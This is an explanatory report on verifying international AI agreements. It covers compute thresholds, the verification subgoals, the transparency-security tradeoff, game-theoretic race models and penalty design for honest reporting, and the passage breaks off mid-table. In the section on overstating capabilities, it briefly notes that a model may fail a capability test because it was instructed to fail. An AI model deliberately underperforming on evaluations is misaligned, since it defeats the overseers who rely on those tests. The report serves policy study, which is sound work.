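# Information and honest reporting in international AI agreements

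## What an agreement on AI has to know

An international agreement on artificial intelligence is a commitment between states about how they, and the companies on their territory, develop and use AI. Researchers have proposed agreements that would cap the size of the largest AI systems, require safety tests before release or restrict military use. Governments have so far agreed to less. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, China and the United States announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes a Brookings Institution fellow who calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely". Nearly every proposal faces the practical difficulty that states may refuse to hold back their own AI development if they cannot trust others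 to do the same (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). Much of the evidence of whether others are doing so is inside the data centres of a few private companies.

A simple agreement might require two rival states to declare to each other every training run above a compute threshold. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, using large amounts of data. Compute is the processing power this takes, which comes mainly from specialised AI chips. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips perform, and the threshold is set in FLOP, say at 10²⁶. A declaration is a party's own report, in this case of where a run took place, how large it was and which model it produced.

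Suppose one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A single site with 29,000 chips can supply that in 100 days, and so can ten sites with 2,900 chips each if engineers can make them work together. Each state therefore needs to know four things about the other: how many AI chips it has and where they are, what the chips at known sites were used for, whether the declared model is the one that the run produced, and whether there are sites it has not declared. Even an exact chip count would not show what the chips computed, and complete records from one data centre would not rule out a run at a hidden one.

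### The four subgoals of verification

Verification means checking, by means the reporting party does not control, that declarations are true and complete. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, built a general framework for it, starting from one that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. Their framework covers activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, and it has four subgoals:

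- 1A: declared models and outputs are genuine, meaning that the developer really did the training or ran the service it describes.
- 1B: those models, with their data and code, have the properties that the developer claims or the rule requires.
- 2A: the declarations account for all large-scale use of the known data centres.
- 2B: no hidden data centres exist, and no large scattered collection of chips that could do the work of one.

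Subgoal 1A guards against lies in a party's declarations, and Subgoal 1B guards against breaches that are declared honestly. For example, a company might openly list training data that contains prohibited biological sequences and hope that nobody notices. Subgoals 2A and 2B deal with undeclared compute, meaning chips, or uses of known chips, that a party has left out of its declarations. If all declared uses comply and no large use is undeclared, then all large uses of compute comply.

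A cheat needs only one gap. Let *d* be the probability that the verifier detects a violation under a given subgoal. A party that knows these odds will cheat where they are lowest, so the detection probability of the whole regime is roughly

*D* = min(*d*₁A, *d*₁B, *d*₂A, *d*₂B).

With detection rates of 95% on the first three and 30% on hidden sites, the regime catches 30% of violations, and better instruments in the known data centres would not raise that figure. Baker and colleagues note that the least-watched route may also be the most expensive, which could push a cheat towards a riskier one. They also note that small violations under several subgoals can add up to a large one, so they suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold within each subgoal at half the overall threshold.

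Other researchers divide the problem differently. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider two violations, unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, distinguish between chips already under monitoring, chips coming out of the factories and hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because a small facility looks much like any other building. Engineering work often deals with data centres the verifier already knows about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for instance, describes a system that addresses 1A and 2A, which both concern such data centres.

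### Missed violations and false alarms

A verifier can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. Its detection probability is the chance that it catches a violation, and its false-alarm rate is the chance that it flags a compliant party.

Measurement error forces a verifier to trade missed violations against false accusations. Suppose a verifier can account for a data centre's work to within 5%. At a site with 100,000 chips, the unexplained margin over 100 days is 500,000 chip-days, about a sixth of the 10²⁶ run described above. At a site with 600,000 chips, it is 3 million chip-days, enough to hide the whole run. If the verifier treated any discrepancy above 1% as suspicious, it would catch more cheating but would also accuse operators whose meters drift or whose jobs crash and restart.

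False alarms can outnumber true ones even when both error rates seem low. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 sites, 20 of which are cheating, with a 90% chance of detecting a cheating site and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest one. On average, they will flag 18 cheating sites and 49 honest ones, so nearly three in four alarms will be false.

Wasil and colleagues also ask for warning before a state has gained any meaningful advantage from a breach, which rules out methods that need years of data. A false accusation between rivals can damage the agreement, and the investigation that follows may expose secrets of a party that did nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier respond to ambiguous evidence in steps, first asking for clarification, then investigating the specific point, then demanding more intrusive checks in a narrow area, and only then seeking a temporary pause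 or a partial penalty.

### What different rules require

How much a party must learn depends on what the agreement forbids or requires. The table compares four kinds of rule, from least to most demanding.

| Rule | What the other side must be able to establish | Subgoals involved |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of incidents | That the event took place and that the notice describes it truthfully | None in full |
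| Limit on compute | How many chips exist, where they are and how large each run was | 1A for the size of the run; 2A; 2B |
| Duty of conduct, such as testing or security | That the developer applied the measure to the real model | 1A and 1B; also 2A and 2B if the duty covers every model |
| Limit on capability | What every relevant model can do, including models nobody has released | All four, with a valid test under 1B |

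A duty to notify can take effect without a count of chips. The parties need a definition of an incident, a contact on each side and some reason to believe the message. The US-China channel shows that even these are hard to settle. Before the two presidents met again in November 2026, a fund manager quoted by The Straits Times was still asking whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer on each side. In Taiwan, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* described the channel as one for major emergencies, a narrower category than incidents in general. The same Straits Times article cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche on a harder problem: it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that no deliberate attack was under way if American AI agents strayed into Chinese infrastructure. The victim may see the intrusion, but any evidence of intent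 would be in the developer's logs. Neither side can infer from silence that nothing has happened. Notification needs the least information because it offers the least assurance. Barnett (2026) describes a similar trade-off in *The Closing Window*. Regimes that rest on liability or on companies' own safety reports may not need comprehensive monitoring of training, according to the paper, but only governments willing to accept considerably less assurance would choose them.

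A limit on compute requires far more information, but all of it concerns physical things and how people use them, so the verifier never has to determine what a model can do. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a procedure in which the verifier locates the chips, rules out facilities that could not support a large run, and checks the records of the rest until the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a violation. The supply chain makes verification easier because advanced chips pass through a chokepoint, a necessary input made by so few parties that others can count or withhold it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

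A compute limit requires more information as time passes. Estimates collected by Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given level of capability between 3-fold and 60-fold. A system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ in two years at the low estimate and less than 3 × 10²² at the high one. Barnett therefore expects that a lasting limit would also have to restrict some research, and states would then need to know what each other's scientists are working on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate methods for verifying such restrictions, grouped by whether they target covert projects, declared organisations, declared chips or the wider spread of the technology.

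Duties of conduct vary too much to share one place on the scale. "This model passed these tests before release" is a claim about one declared model, and Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can skip or simplify some subgoals for such narrow claims. Verifying "We test every model" requires all four subgoals, since an untested model may sit in an undeclared data centre. Security practices leave fewer traces in records of chip use, and staff may be a better source. Some promises about conduct are almost impossible to check through compute. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to the US Treasury secretary's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Each state would have to look inside the other's chain of command to check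 that promise.

A limit on capability, such as a ban on any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, requires the most information. The verifier must know that it is testing the right model, that the test leaks nothing to either side, and that the test measures the ability in question. Scher and Thiergart think that technical progress could solve the first two problems but still leave many important properties impossible to check, because the science of capability evaluation, the testing of what a model can do, is at an early stage. The rule also has to cover internal models, which a developer has trained or uses in-house but has not released, so testing released products would not be enough. A breach is also hard to undo, because a state that deleted a forbidden model could not easily prove that it had kept no copy. Barnett observes that the weights of the leading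 open models come to about one terabyte, and that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

### Who holds the information

An AI system's developer knows the most about it, because the developer has the weights, training data, code, internal test results and logs of what went wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the information gap between developers and everyone else among the main obstacles to policy, and notes that companies usually limit what they disclose about training data. Economists call this private information, meaning that one party knows something about itself that others cannot observe.

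A developer's home government can demand some of this information by law, and it can see imports, power connections and its own military sites. It may still know less than an outsider would assume. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) warns that governments can come to rely on private systems developed outside public debate about safety. In defence and intelligence, states also hide the tasks and data for which they use AI, while contracts and commercial pressure discourage developers from revealing failures there.

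A rival government has satellites, customs records, financial intelligence and spies. It can estimate how much hardware exists far better than it can tell what that hardware was used for. The public has building permits, company documents, commercial satellite images and whatever products it can try. These sources give a partial picture. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but placed only 15% of the total in identified facilities.

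A declaration under an international agreement thus usually goes from the developer to its home government and then to the rival government, and either the developer or the home government can alter it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a cross-check in which developers notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the chips confirms the notice before granting access. Baker and colleagues would use the same reporting chain to assign blame. A host government should normally spot a violation on its territory before foreign inspectors do, so failing to report it invites suspicion of complicity. That inference is weaker when the government knows little about what its own companies are doing.

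### Why a party might misreport

The most obvious reason for a state to understate its chips or the abilities of its models is to escape a limit, so that it keeps the economic and military value of AI while its rival holds back. Barnett suggests that governments expecting a ban could stockpile chips before any agreement exists. States that comply may also want to keep some facilities secret. Few would admit foreign inspectors to a military data centre, even if it ran only permitted work.

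States can also gain by overstating their AI capabilities, though this argument rests more on the logic of bargaining than on documented cases. A state that fears attack or coercion benefits if its rival overestimates its AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the parties' incentives in negotiations may depend sensitively on the gap between the leading state and the next. A lagging state that appears close behind gives the leader more reason to accept a mutual cap. If the agreement bases each party's allowance on its existing stock of chips, a party that declares more chips than it has gets a larger allowance.

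A rival can expose a lie that overstates a model's capabilities more easily than one that understates them. If a state claims that its model can break into a hardened network, the rival can ask for a demonstration, although this would reveal something about the method. But no number of failed attempts can prove a state's claim that its model cannot do so, because the model may need a better prompt or may have been instructed to fail. A capability limit depends on claims that a model cannot do something.

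Barnett stresses that even an honest government that has tracked every chip on its soil must still convince its rivals that it has, and the evidence that would convince them may be what it most wants to keep secret. Monitoring strong enough to expose cheating may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit, a problem known as the transparency-security tradeoff. How serious the problem is depends on what states have to declare. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of who owns which data centres fairly tolerable, given that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Declarations of use would be harder to accept, because they would contain model weights and algorithms.

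Any rule that relies on self-reporting must meet two conditions. A party must do at least as well by reporting honestly as by lying, which economists call incentive compatibility. It must also do at least as well by joining the agreement as by staying out, which is the participation condition. Harsh penalties and deep inspections encourage honest reporting but can deter parties from joining.

Both conditions assume that the party knows the truth about itself. That assumption is mostly fair for chips and training runs, but often not for capabilities. The UN Scientific Advisory Board writes that many properties of the most advanced models are difficult to verify "even by their own developers", since the techniques for examining a model's inner workings remain inadequate. A developer can therefore file a false declaration in good faith. A penalty for false claims about capability would punish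 developers that were mistaken as well as those that lied, and a duty to report only known dangers would favour developers that had not looked for them.

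## Models of rivalry: when sharing information helps and when it harms

A state that opens its data centres to a rival may reassure it by proving compliance, but the inspection may also help the rival plan an attack, or show the rival that it has nearly caught up and should hurry. Political scientists and economists study this trade-off with formal models, working out what self-interested parties would do under a few precisely stated assumptions. They reach different conclusions about whether disclosure makes a race safer, largely because they make different assumptions about what a party can still do after it has learned something.

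### Enough monitoring, but not too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) asks why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms. Arming is expensive (the world's militaries took about 2.2% of global output in 2016), and two rivals could both do better by agreeing to the outcome an arms race would produce and saving the money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let inspectors in, and they set out to explain why states so seldom do.

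The model has two states, a host and a monitor. The host could secretly build up its arms. The monitor wants to prevent that, and can respond with sanctions, a build-up of its own or war. The host decides whether to allow more monitoring than the monitor can manage with satellites and spies. Under a deal, the host promises not to arm in return for a larger share of whatever the two states are disputing. It loses the extra share if the monitor catches it cheating.

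The host complies if cheating would cost it at least as much as it stands to gain. Let *p* be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, *G* the value of success to the host compared with what it gets once the deal has collapsed, *c* the cost of the effort, *S* the largest reward the monitor can offer for compliance, and τ the detection probability. Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, the condition is

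[*p* + τ(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *pG* − *c*.

The right side is the expected gain from cheating. The left side is the reward at stake multiplied by the chance that the effort comes to light, either because it succeeds and everyone sees the result or because the monitor spots it first. Suppose, for example, that *p* = 0.1, *G* = 74, *c* = 1 and *S* = 10. The expected gain from cheating is then 6.4. With τ = 0.6, the effort comes to light 64% of the time, for an expected loss of 6.4, so 0.6 is the least monitoring that deters cheating. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

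Monitoring can also reveal too much. Inspectors looking for banned weapons may see air defences, supply stocks and guard routines too. If they learn enough, the monitoring state does better by attacking or out-arming the host than by keeping the deal. A host that foresees this will refuse to allow that much access. Coe and Vaynman call this limit the security requirement, and the two requirements together form the transparency-security tradeoff.

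An extension of the invented example shows how a deal can fail. Suppose the host accepts leakage of at most 0.3, on a scale where 1 would expose everything, and leakage is *k* times the level of monitoring. The host will then accept monitoring up to 0.3/*k*. At *k* = 0.7 this limit is 0.43, below the 0.6 that deterrence needs, so no deal exists. At *k* = 0.4 it is 0.75, so any level from 0.6 to 0.75 works. A deal is possible only when *k* is 0.5 or less. A stronger temptation to cheat raises the minimum level of monitoring. If the host could arm faster, so that deterrence needed 0.8, there would be no deal even at *k* = 0.4.

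Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring reveals nothing of military use, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because the host loses nothing by opening up completely. In their model, leaks of militarily useful information prevent agreements, and the amount leaked depends on the weapon and the host. Weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods need closer inspection for the same chance of detection. A host that keeps other secrets in the same buildings reveals more with each visit.

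They test the idea on three episodes. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies and newspapers could count, but not aircraft or armies. Limiting those would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The treaty that followed allowed narrower inspections, and American negotiators had devised a sensor for a missile factory that would identify the banned type without revealing technical details of the others, which in the example corresponds to lowering *k*.

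The third episode is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the security office that both hid weapons work and protected Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it feared that inspections would help the United States overthrow the regime. The CIA had in fact penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials largely missed this motive and took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. The episode supports the tradeoff but departs from the model, in which both states know how much monitoring would expose. Other states could easily misread a government's refusal to let foreigners into an AI data centre in the same way.

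Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these episodes account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. That is good evidence that the tradeoff comes up often, but weaker evidence that it decided each outcome. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is so difficult because no monitoring can satisfy one side's hawks without alarming the other side.

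### When rivals learn how close they are

Information can also do harm without any attack, by changing how carefully a state develops its own technology. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model two states that compete to build something powerful and dangerous, with advanced AI among their examples. Each state has a research capability, drawn at random, and chooses once how much safety to invest in, from 0 to 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. A state that leads by *d* in performance wins with probability

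1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 1, luck matters a great deal, and a lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time. At *m* = 6 the same lead wins 95% of the time.

The winner then uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves both states with nothing. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η is enmity, or how much the loser minds the rival's victory.

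Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations: states don't know even their own capabilities, each state knows only its own, or both states' capabilities are public. When each state knows only its own capability, a strong state can maintain safety because it will probably win anyway. A weak state cuts safety in the hope of catching up, and the danger arises when it wins.

When information is public, the gap between the two states determines how safely they act. If the gap is wide, the leader can be careful and still win, and the laggard gains little by sacrificing safety. If it is narrow, a small sacrifice of safety may decide who wins, so both states make it. In the limiting case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, a gap of 0.09 gives a safety level of 0.1, and therefore a 90% chance of disaster.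 A gap of 0.45 gives a 50% chance, and a gap of 0.9 or more eliminates the risk.

Disclosure therefore lowers risk when rivals' capabilities are far apart and raises it when they are close, so its overall effect depends on how often each case occurs and how decisive the race is. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with η at 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.44, public information carries less risk than private information when *m* is below about 6, and more risk above it. When luck plays a large part, even close rivals gain little from cutting corners. States that do not know their own capability never run more risk than states that know only their own. This result is hard to turn into policy, since a developer cannot unlearn what its model can do, but it shows that more knowledge does not in itself make a race safer.

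In an extension of the model, the loser's carelessness can also cause the disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, and risk rises. This version suits AI better, because several developers may run dangerous systems at once.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical cases chosen to fit it. In the late 1950s the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States built rapidly in response. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviets had 4. Honest disclosure might have prevented that build-up. Revealing information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the launch of the Sputnik satellite showed that the race was close and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme he had allowed to fall behind.

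The modelled states choose a safety level once and cannot change it after seeing what their rival does. The paper notes that information can play a different role when states can make agreements and react to each other's behaviour.

### Pacing, racing and hidden progress

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that can react at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. The paper appeared in September 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In the model, each firm chooses its speed of development continuously, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms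 face a hazard (a risk per unit of time) of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at the smaller rate β.

In the racing pattern, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind races to catch up while the leader waits, provided it is not too far ahead of safety. Once the firms are level, they advance together at the speed of safety research. Either pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by departing from it alone. Which pattern meets this condition depends on the effective hazard, the constant level of risk that would make racing as valuable as it is under the changing risk the firms face.

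- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain pacing.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both patterns are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and the racing pattern is not.

The lower cutoff is the profit growth that the firms give up if they slow down together. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up if it slows down while its rival does not. Suppose that a joint slowdown lowers the growth rate of profits by 0.2 a year and that α is twice β. The cutoffs are then hazards of 0.2 and 0.4 a year, or annual chances of disaster of about 18% and 33%. Firms would race despite an enormous risk because in this model a disaster costs them only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also counted the losses to society would pace more readily. A government would have good reason to count those losses.

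Between the cutoffs, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9, where the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If its rival always races, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down for a while and 0.3448 by racing. It therefore races, even though two level firms would each earn 0.40 if both paced and only 0.34 if both raced. A leader that is already far ahead of safety research may keep racing in any case, because the pause would have to be too long, so pacing is easier to begin before a long period of racing than after one.

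Firms can respond only to what they observe, and in a further version of the model, a rival's capability becomes visible only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys an AI model it has so far used only internally. A firm that secretly races during a lag of length *L* builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead afterwards. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, even a very short lag prevents the firms from sustaining pacing. If it is above the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing at any lag. Between the two, provided the hazard can never rise past the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing up to some maximum lag. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to a hazard that stays constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety, using the other settings from their example, including its discount rate of 3.

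| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (lower cutoff) | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 (upper cutoff) | No limit |

One unit of time here is the time two racing firms take to multiply their profits by about 2.7. If that took a year, pacing would survive a lag of about one month at a hazard of 0.6 and seven months at 0.9. The settings are arbitrary and make the firms very impatient, so only the pattern applies to real cases, which is that even a short period of secrecy destroys restraint when the danger is barely enough to justify it.

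Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, working inside the company. Visibility makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, since in the version with a lag, joint racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is. Their analysis also assumes that an internal AI model creates neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. If internal models can cause disasters, the lag also hides some of the danger.

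The two race models disagree most about evenly matched rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect such rivals to cut safety when they discover how close they are, whereas Fudenberg and Koh treat a level start as the natural basis for pacing. The models differ in several ways, including the prize for winning, but much of the disagreement probably comes from whether rivals can respond to each other. A single announcement that the rival is close gives each side a reason to hurry, while a steady flow of information also lets each side threaten to speed up if the other does. An agreement with regular, prompt reports therefore looks safer for close rivals than one with a single disclosure.

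### How people behaved in a simulated race

The models assume that parties weigh risks correctly and respond sensibly to each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how real people behaved in such a race. The study recruited 471 participants online and analysed the decisions of 338, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved it forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner received a prize worth £2, but a setback could wipe out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that differed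 between groups.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Share of Unsafe choices (from round 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. Participants were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, behaved somewhat less safely than the others.

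The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis. The clearest pattern was imitation. In the fullest model, if a player had just chosen Safe and the race was about even, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In the preregistered analysis, the same association fell just short of significance. The evidence on falling behind is even weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step the player was ahead, but this was significant in only one of the two full models (*p* = 0.048 and 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the association was slightly in the opposite direction.

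Imitation fits the assumption behind Fudenberg and Koh's pacing, that a party will race if it sees its rival race. It also suggests how an accidental or mistaken signal could set off a race. The lack of any difference between 60% and 90% is harder to reconcile with the models. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated that, among four simple strategies, the only equilibrium at 90% was to start Safe and then copy the opponent, yet participants in that group chose Unsafe more than half the time. Models in which greater danger reliably produces greater caution may overestimate how cautious people become, at least when only a few pounds are at stake.

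The experiment cannot show whether disclosure helps, because all the players saw each other's moves and positions and there was no group without that information to compare them with. The experiment also differs from both race models, in which a disaster hurts everyone and a leader therefore has a reason to care about its rival's safety. The participants did not have that reason, because a setback hurt only the player who took the risk.

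### Better analysis exposes more of everything

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article for the website War on the Rocks, applies the transparency-security tradeoff to AI. Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement under which China and the United States declare every training run above a compute threshold in advance and allow it to be monitored. The agreement does not limit what either country may develop, but it gives each one warning of what the other is doing.

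A large training cluster is easier to find than a biological laboratory, but the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor who checks the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable work.

Daley accepts that better sensors and software can let states verify more while intruding less, as optimists hope, but adds that the same software extracts more secrets from the same records. A series of bare compliance reports may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and records of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival can combine such reports with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and publications. It can also keep the data and reanalyse them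 years later, so the host has to allow for inferences that nobody can draw yet.

In the worked example, better analysis helps only if it lowers *k*. Suppose a set of records gives monitoring of 0.6 and leakage of 0.24, so that *k* is 0.4. New software raises monitoring to 0.75 and leakage to 0.42, which makes *k* 0.56. The host could hand over fewer records until monitoring fell back to 0.6, but leakage would still be 0.34, above the host's limit of 0.3, so a deal that was possible before the new software no longer is.

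Daley expects this to reinforce itself. A host that fears leakage restricts its data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which leaks more information. How much doubt to accept is a political decision, as it was in the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. Daley gives good reasons why leakage could outpace detection, but he measures neither. The sensor from the missile negotiations also shows that engineers can sometimes improve the balance between them.

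His main remedy, which he calls filterability, is of that kind. The monitoring system should separate the one fact that matters, such as whether a run stayed below the threshold, from everything else it could reveal. The host should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Independent tests should measure how much leaks out when the monitor asks repeated questions or adds data from elsewhere. Daley points to recent work that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he regards it as conjecture that such methods would work against a hostile state. Even if they did, they could not limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. Coe and Vaynman suggest handing the monitoring to a third party that would report only whether the host complies. In principle that removes the tradeoff, but only if both states trust the third party.

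Technical safeguards do not help if one side does not want mutual warning, so the participation condition still applies. Daley concedes that his agreement makes sense only while neither side expects a small lead to last. A leader that expects its advantage to become durable and decisive would give the laggard useful warning and get little in return.

Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that a rival could win the leader's consent by offering concessions, since the parties in the model divide something of fixed size. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that this describes a race for a transformative technology, where the winner's gain in power may be sudden and very large. Fear of a shared disaster could still restrain a confident leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may wait for its rival if the hazard is high enough and safety research is not too far behind. The most difficult partner for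 an agreement is therefore a leader that believes, rightly or wrongly, that its advantage is permanent and the danger is small.

### What the models can and cannot settle

A formal model can refute a general claim with a single counterexample. Emery-Xu and colleagues refute both the view that openness always makes a race safer and the view that secrecy always does. Models also show which quantities an answer depends on. For example, the argument that inspections of data centres would make war more likely is a claim about *k*, and the fear that disclosure would set off a sprint is a claim about decisiveness.

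Nobody has measured these quantities for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging decisiveness by how confident states are that research will progress quickly, but this measures beliefs, which may differ between rivals. A government that sees AI as a winner-takes-all race would disagree with one that expects years of close competition about whether the same disclosure is safe. All three models assume that the parties agree on such basic facts.

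These models also leave out false alarms. In Coe and Vaynman's model the monitor may miss cheating but never suspects a compliant host, and in Fudenberg and Koh's each firm eventually sees exactly what the other has done. Real monitoring makes mistakes. One way to sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model is for the firms to race forever after any departure. Under that rule, if monitoring had a 5% chance each year of wrongly reporting a departure, two firms that never cheated would have only a 60% chance of still pacing after ten years. Parties to an agreement with imperfect monitoring would need to respond in steps, as Baker and colleagues propose, even though a milder response deters less.

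Finally, the models treat each side as a single decision-maker, and information reaches the rival without anyone having to report it. Capabilities are public, private or visible only after a fixed time. Under a real agreement, much of the information would come from declarations, and whether companies and governments make them honestly depends on fines, rewards and what their own employees are willing to disclose.

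## Models of honest reporting: penalties, rewards and insiders

When a government asks a company how much compute it has used, the government cannot see the true amount, and the company may profit from misreporting it. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that deals with this problem. Economists in this field start from the outcome they want and look for rules under which self-interested parties with private information will produce it.

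Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, credit the revelation principle, a fundamental result in the field, to Allan Gibbard and Roger Myerson. Under this principle, if any set of rules can achieve an outcome, so can a scheme that asks each party for its private information and makes the truth its best answer. Suppose a treaty allots chips according to declared stocks, and every state does best by overstating its stock by a fifth. The treaty's administrators could ask for true stocks and add the fifth themselves. Each state would then get what its best lie would have got it, so it would have no reason to lie.

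Negotiators can therefore limit their search to honest schemes, because an outcome that no honest scheme can achieve is also out of reach of any arrangement of hints, haggling and tolerated exaggeration. But the principle doesn't guarantee that an honest scheme exists. It also assumes that whoever collects the reports will use them only as promised. A rival state cannot easily make that promise, because it cannot forget what it has learned about the other side's data centres.

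A reporting scheme must make parties better off being honest than cheating (incentive compatibility) and better off joining than staying out (participation). The size of the penalty affects both conditions.

### How large the penalty can be

A simple model from 2026, by a self-described non-specialist in game theory, puts the two conditions together. It is an illustration with invented numbers. One developer chooses whether to join an agreement and comply, join and secretly cheat, or stay out. Membership is worth V and compliance costs C. A cheat avoids that cost and gains a further G, but pays H to hide what it is doing. The penalty F may be a fine or the loss of a licence or market access. It falls on a cheat with probability p_cheat and, through enforcement errors, on a compliant developer with probability p_honest. The three choices are then worth:

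- complying: V − C − p_honest × F
- cheating: V + G − H − p_cheat × F
- staying out: 0

Complying is the best of the three only if

(G + C − H) / (p_cheat − p_honest) < F < (V − C) / p_honest.

The left side is the smallest penalty that deters cheating. Only the difference between the two probabilities matters, because a developer that may be penalized even if it is honest has less reason not to cheat. The right side is the largest penalty at which an honest developer will still join, given the risk of being penalized wrongly.

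The penalty must lie between 1.02 and 4.67 when V = 0.48, C = 0.20, G = 0.35, H = 0.10, p_cheat = 0.50 and p_honest = 0.06. The amounts could be in billions of euros. At a penalty of 1.46, complying is worth 0.19 and cheating is worth 0.

The model's sensitivity analysis varies each input by 50% in either direction. The table applies the same formulas to larger changes, none of which leaves a workable penalty.

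| Change | Smallest penalty that deters | Largest penalty at which joining pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 4.67 |
| Gain from cheating rises from 0.35 to 3 | 7.05 | 4.67 |
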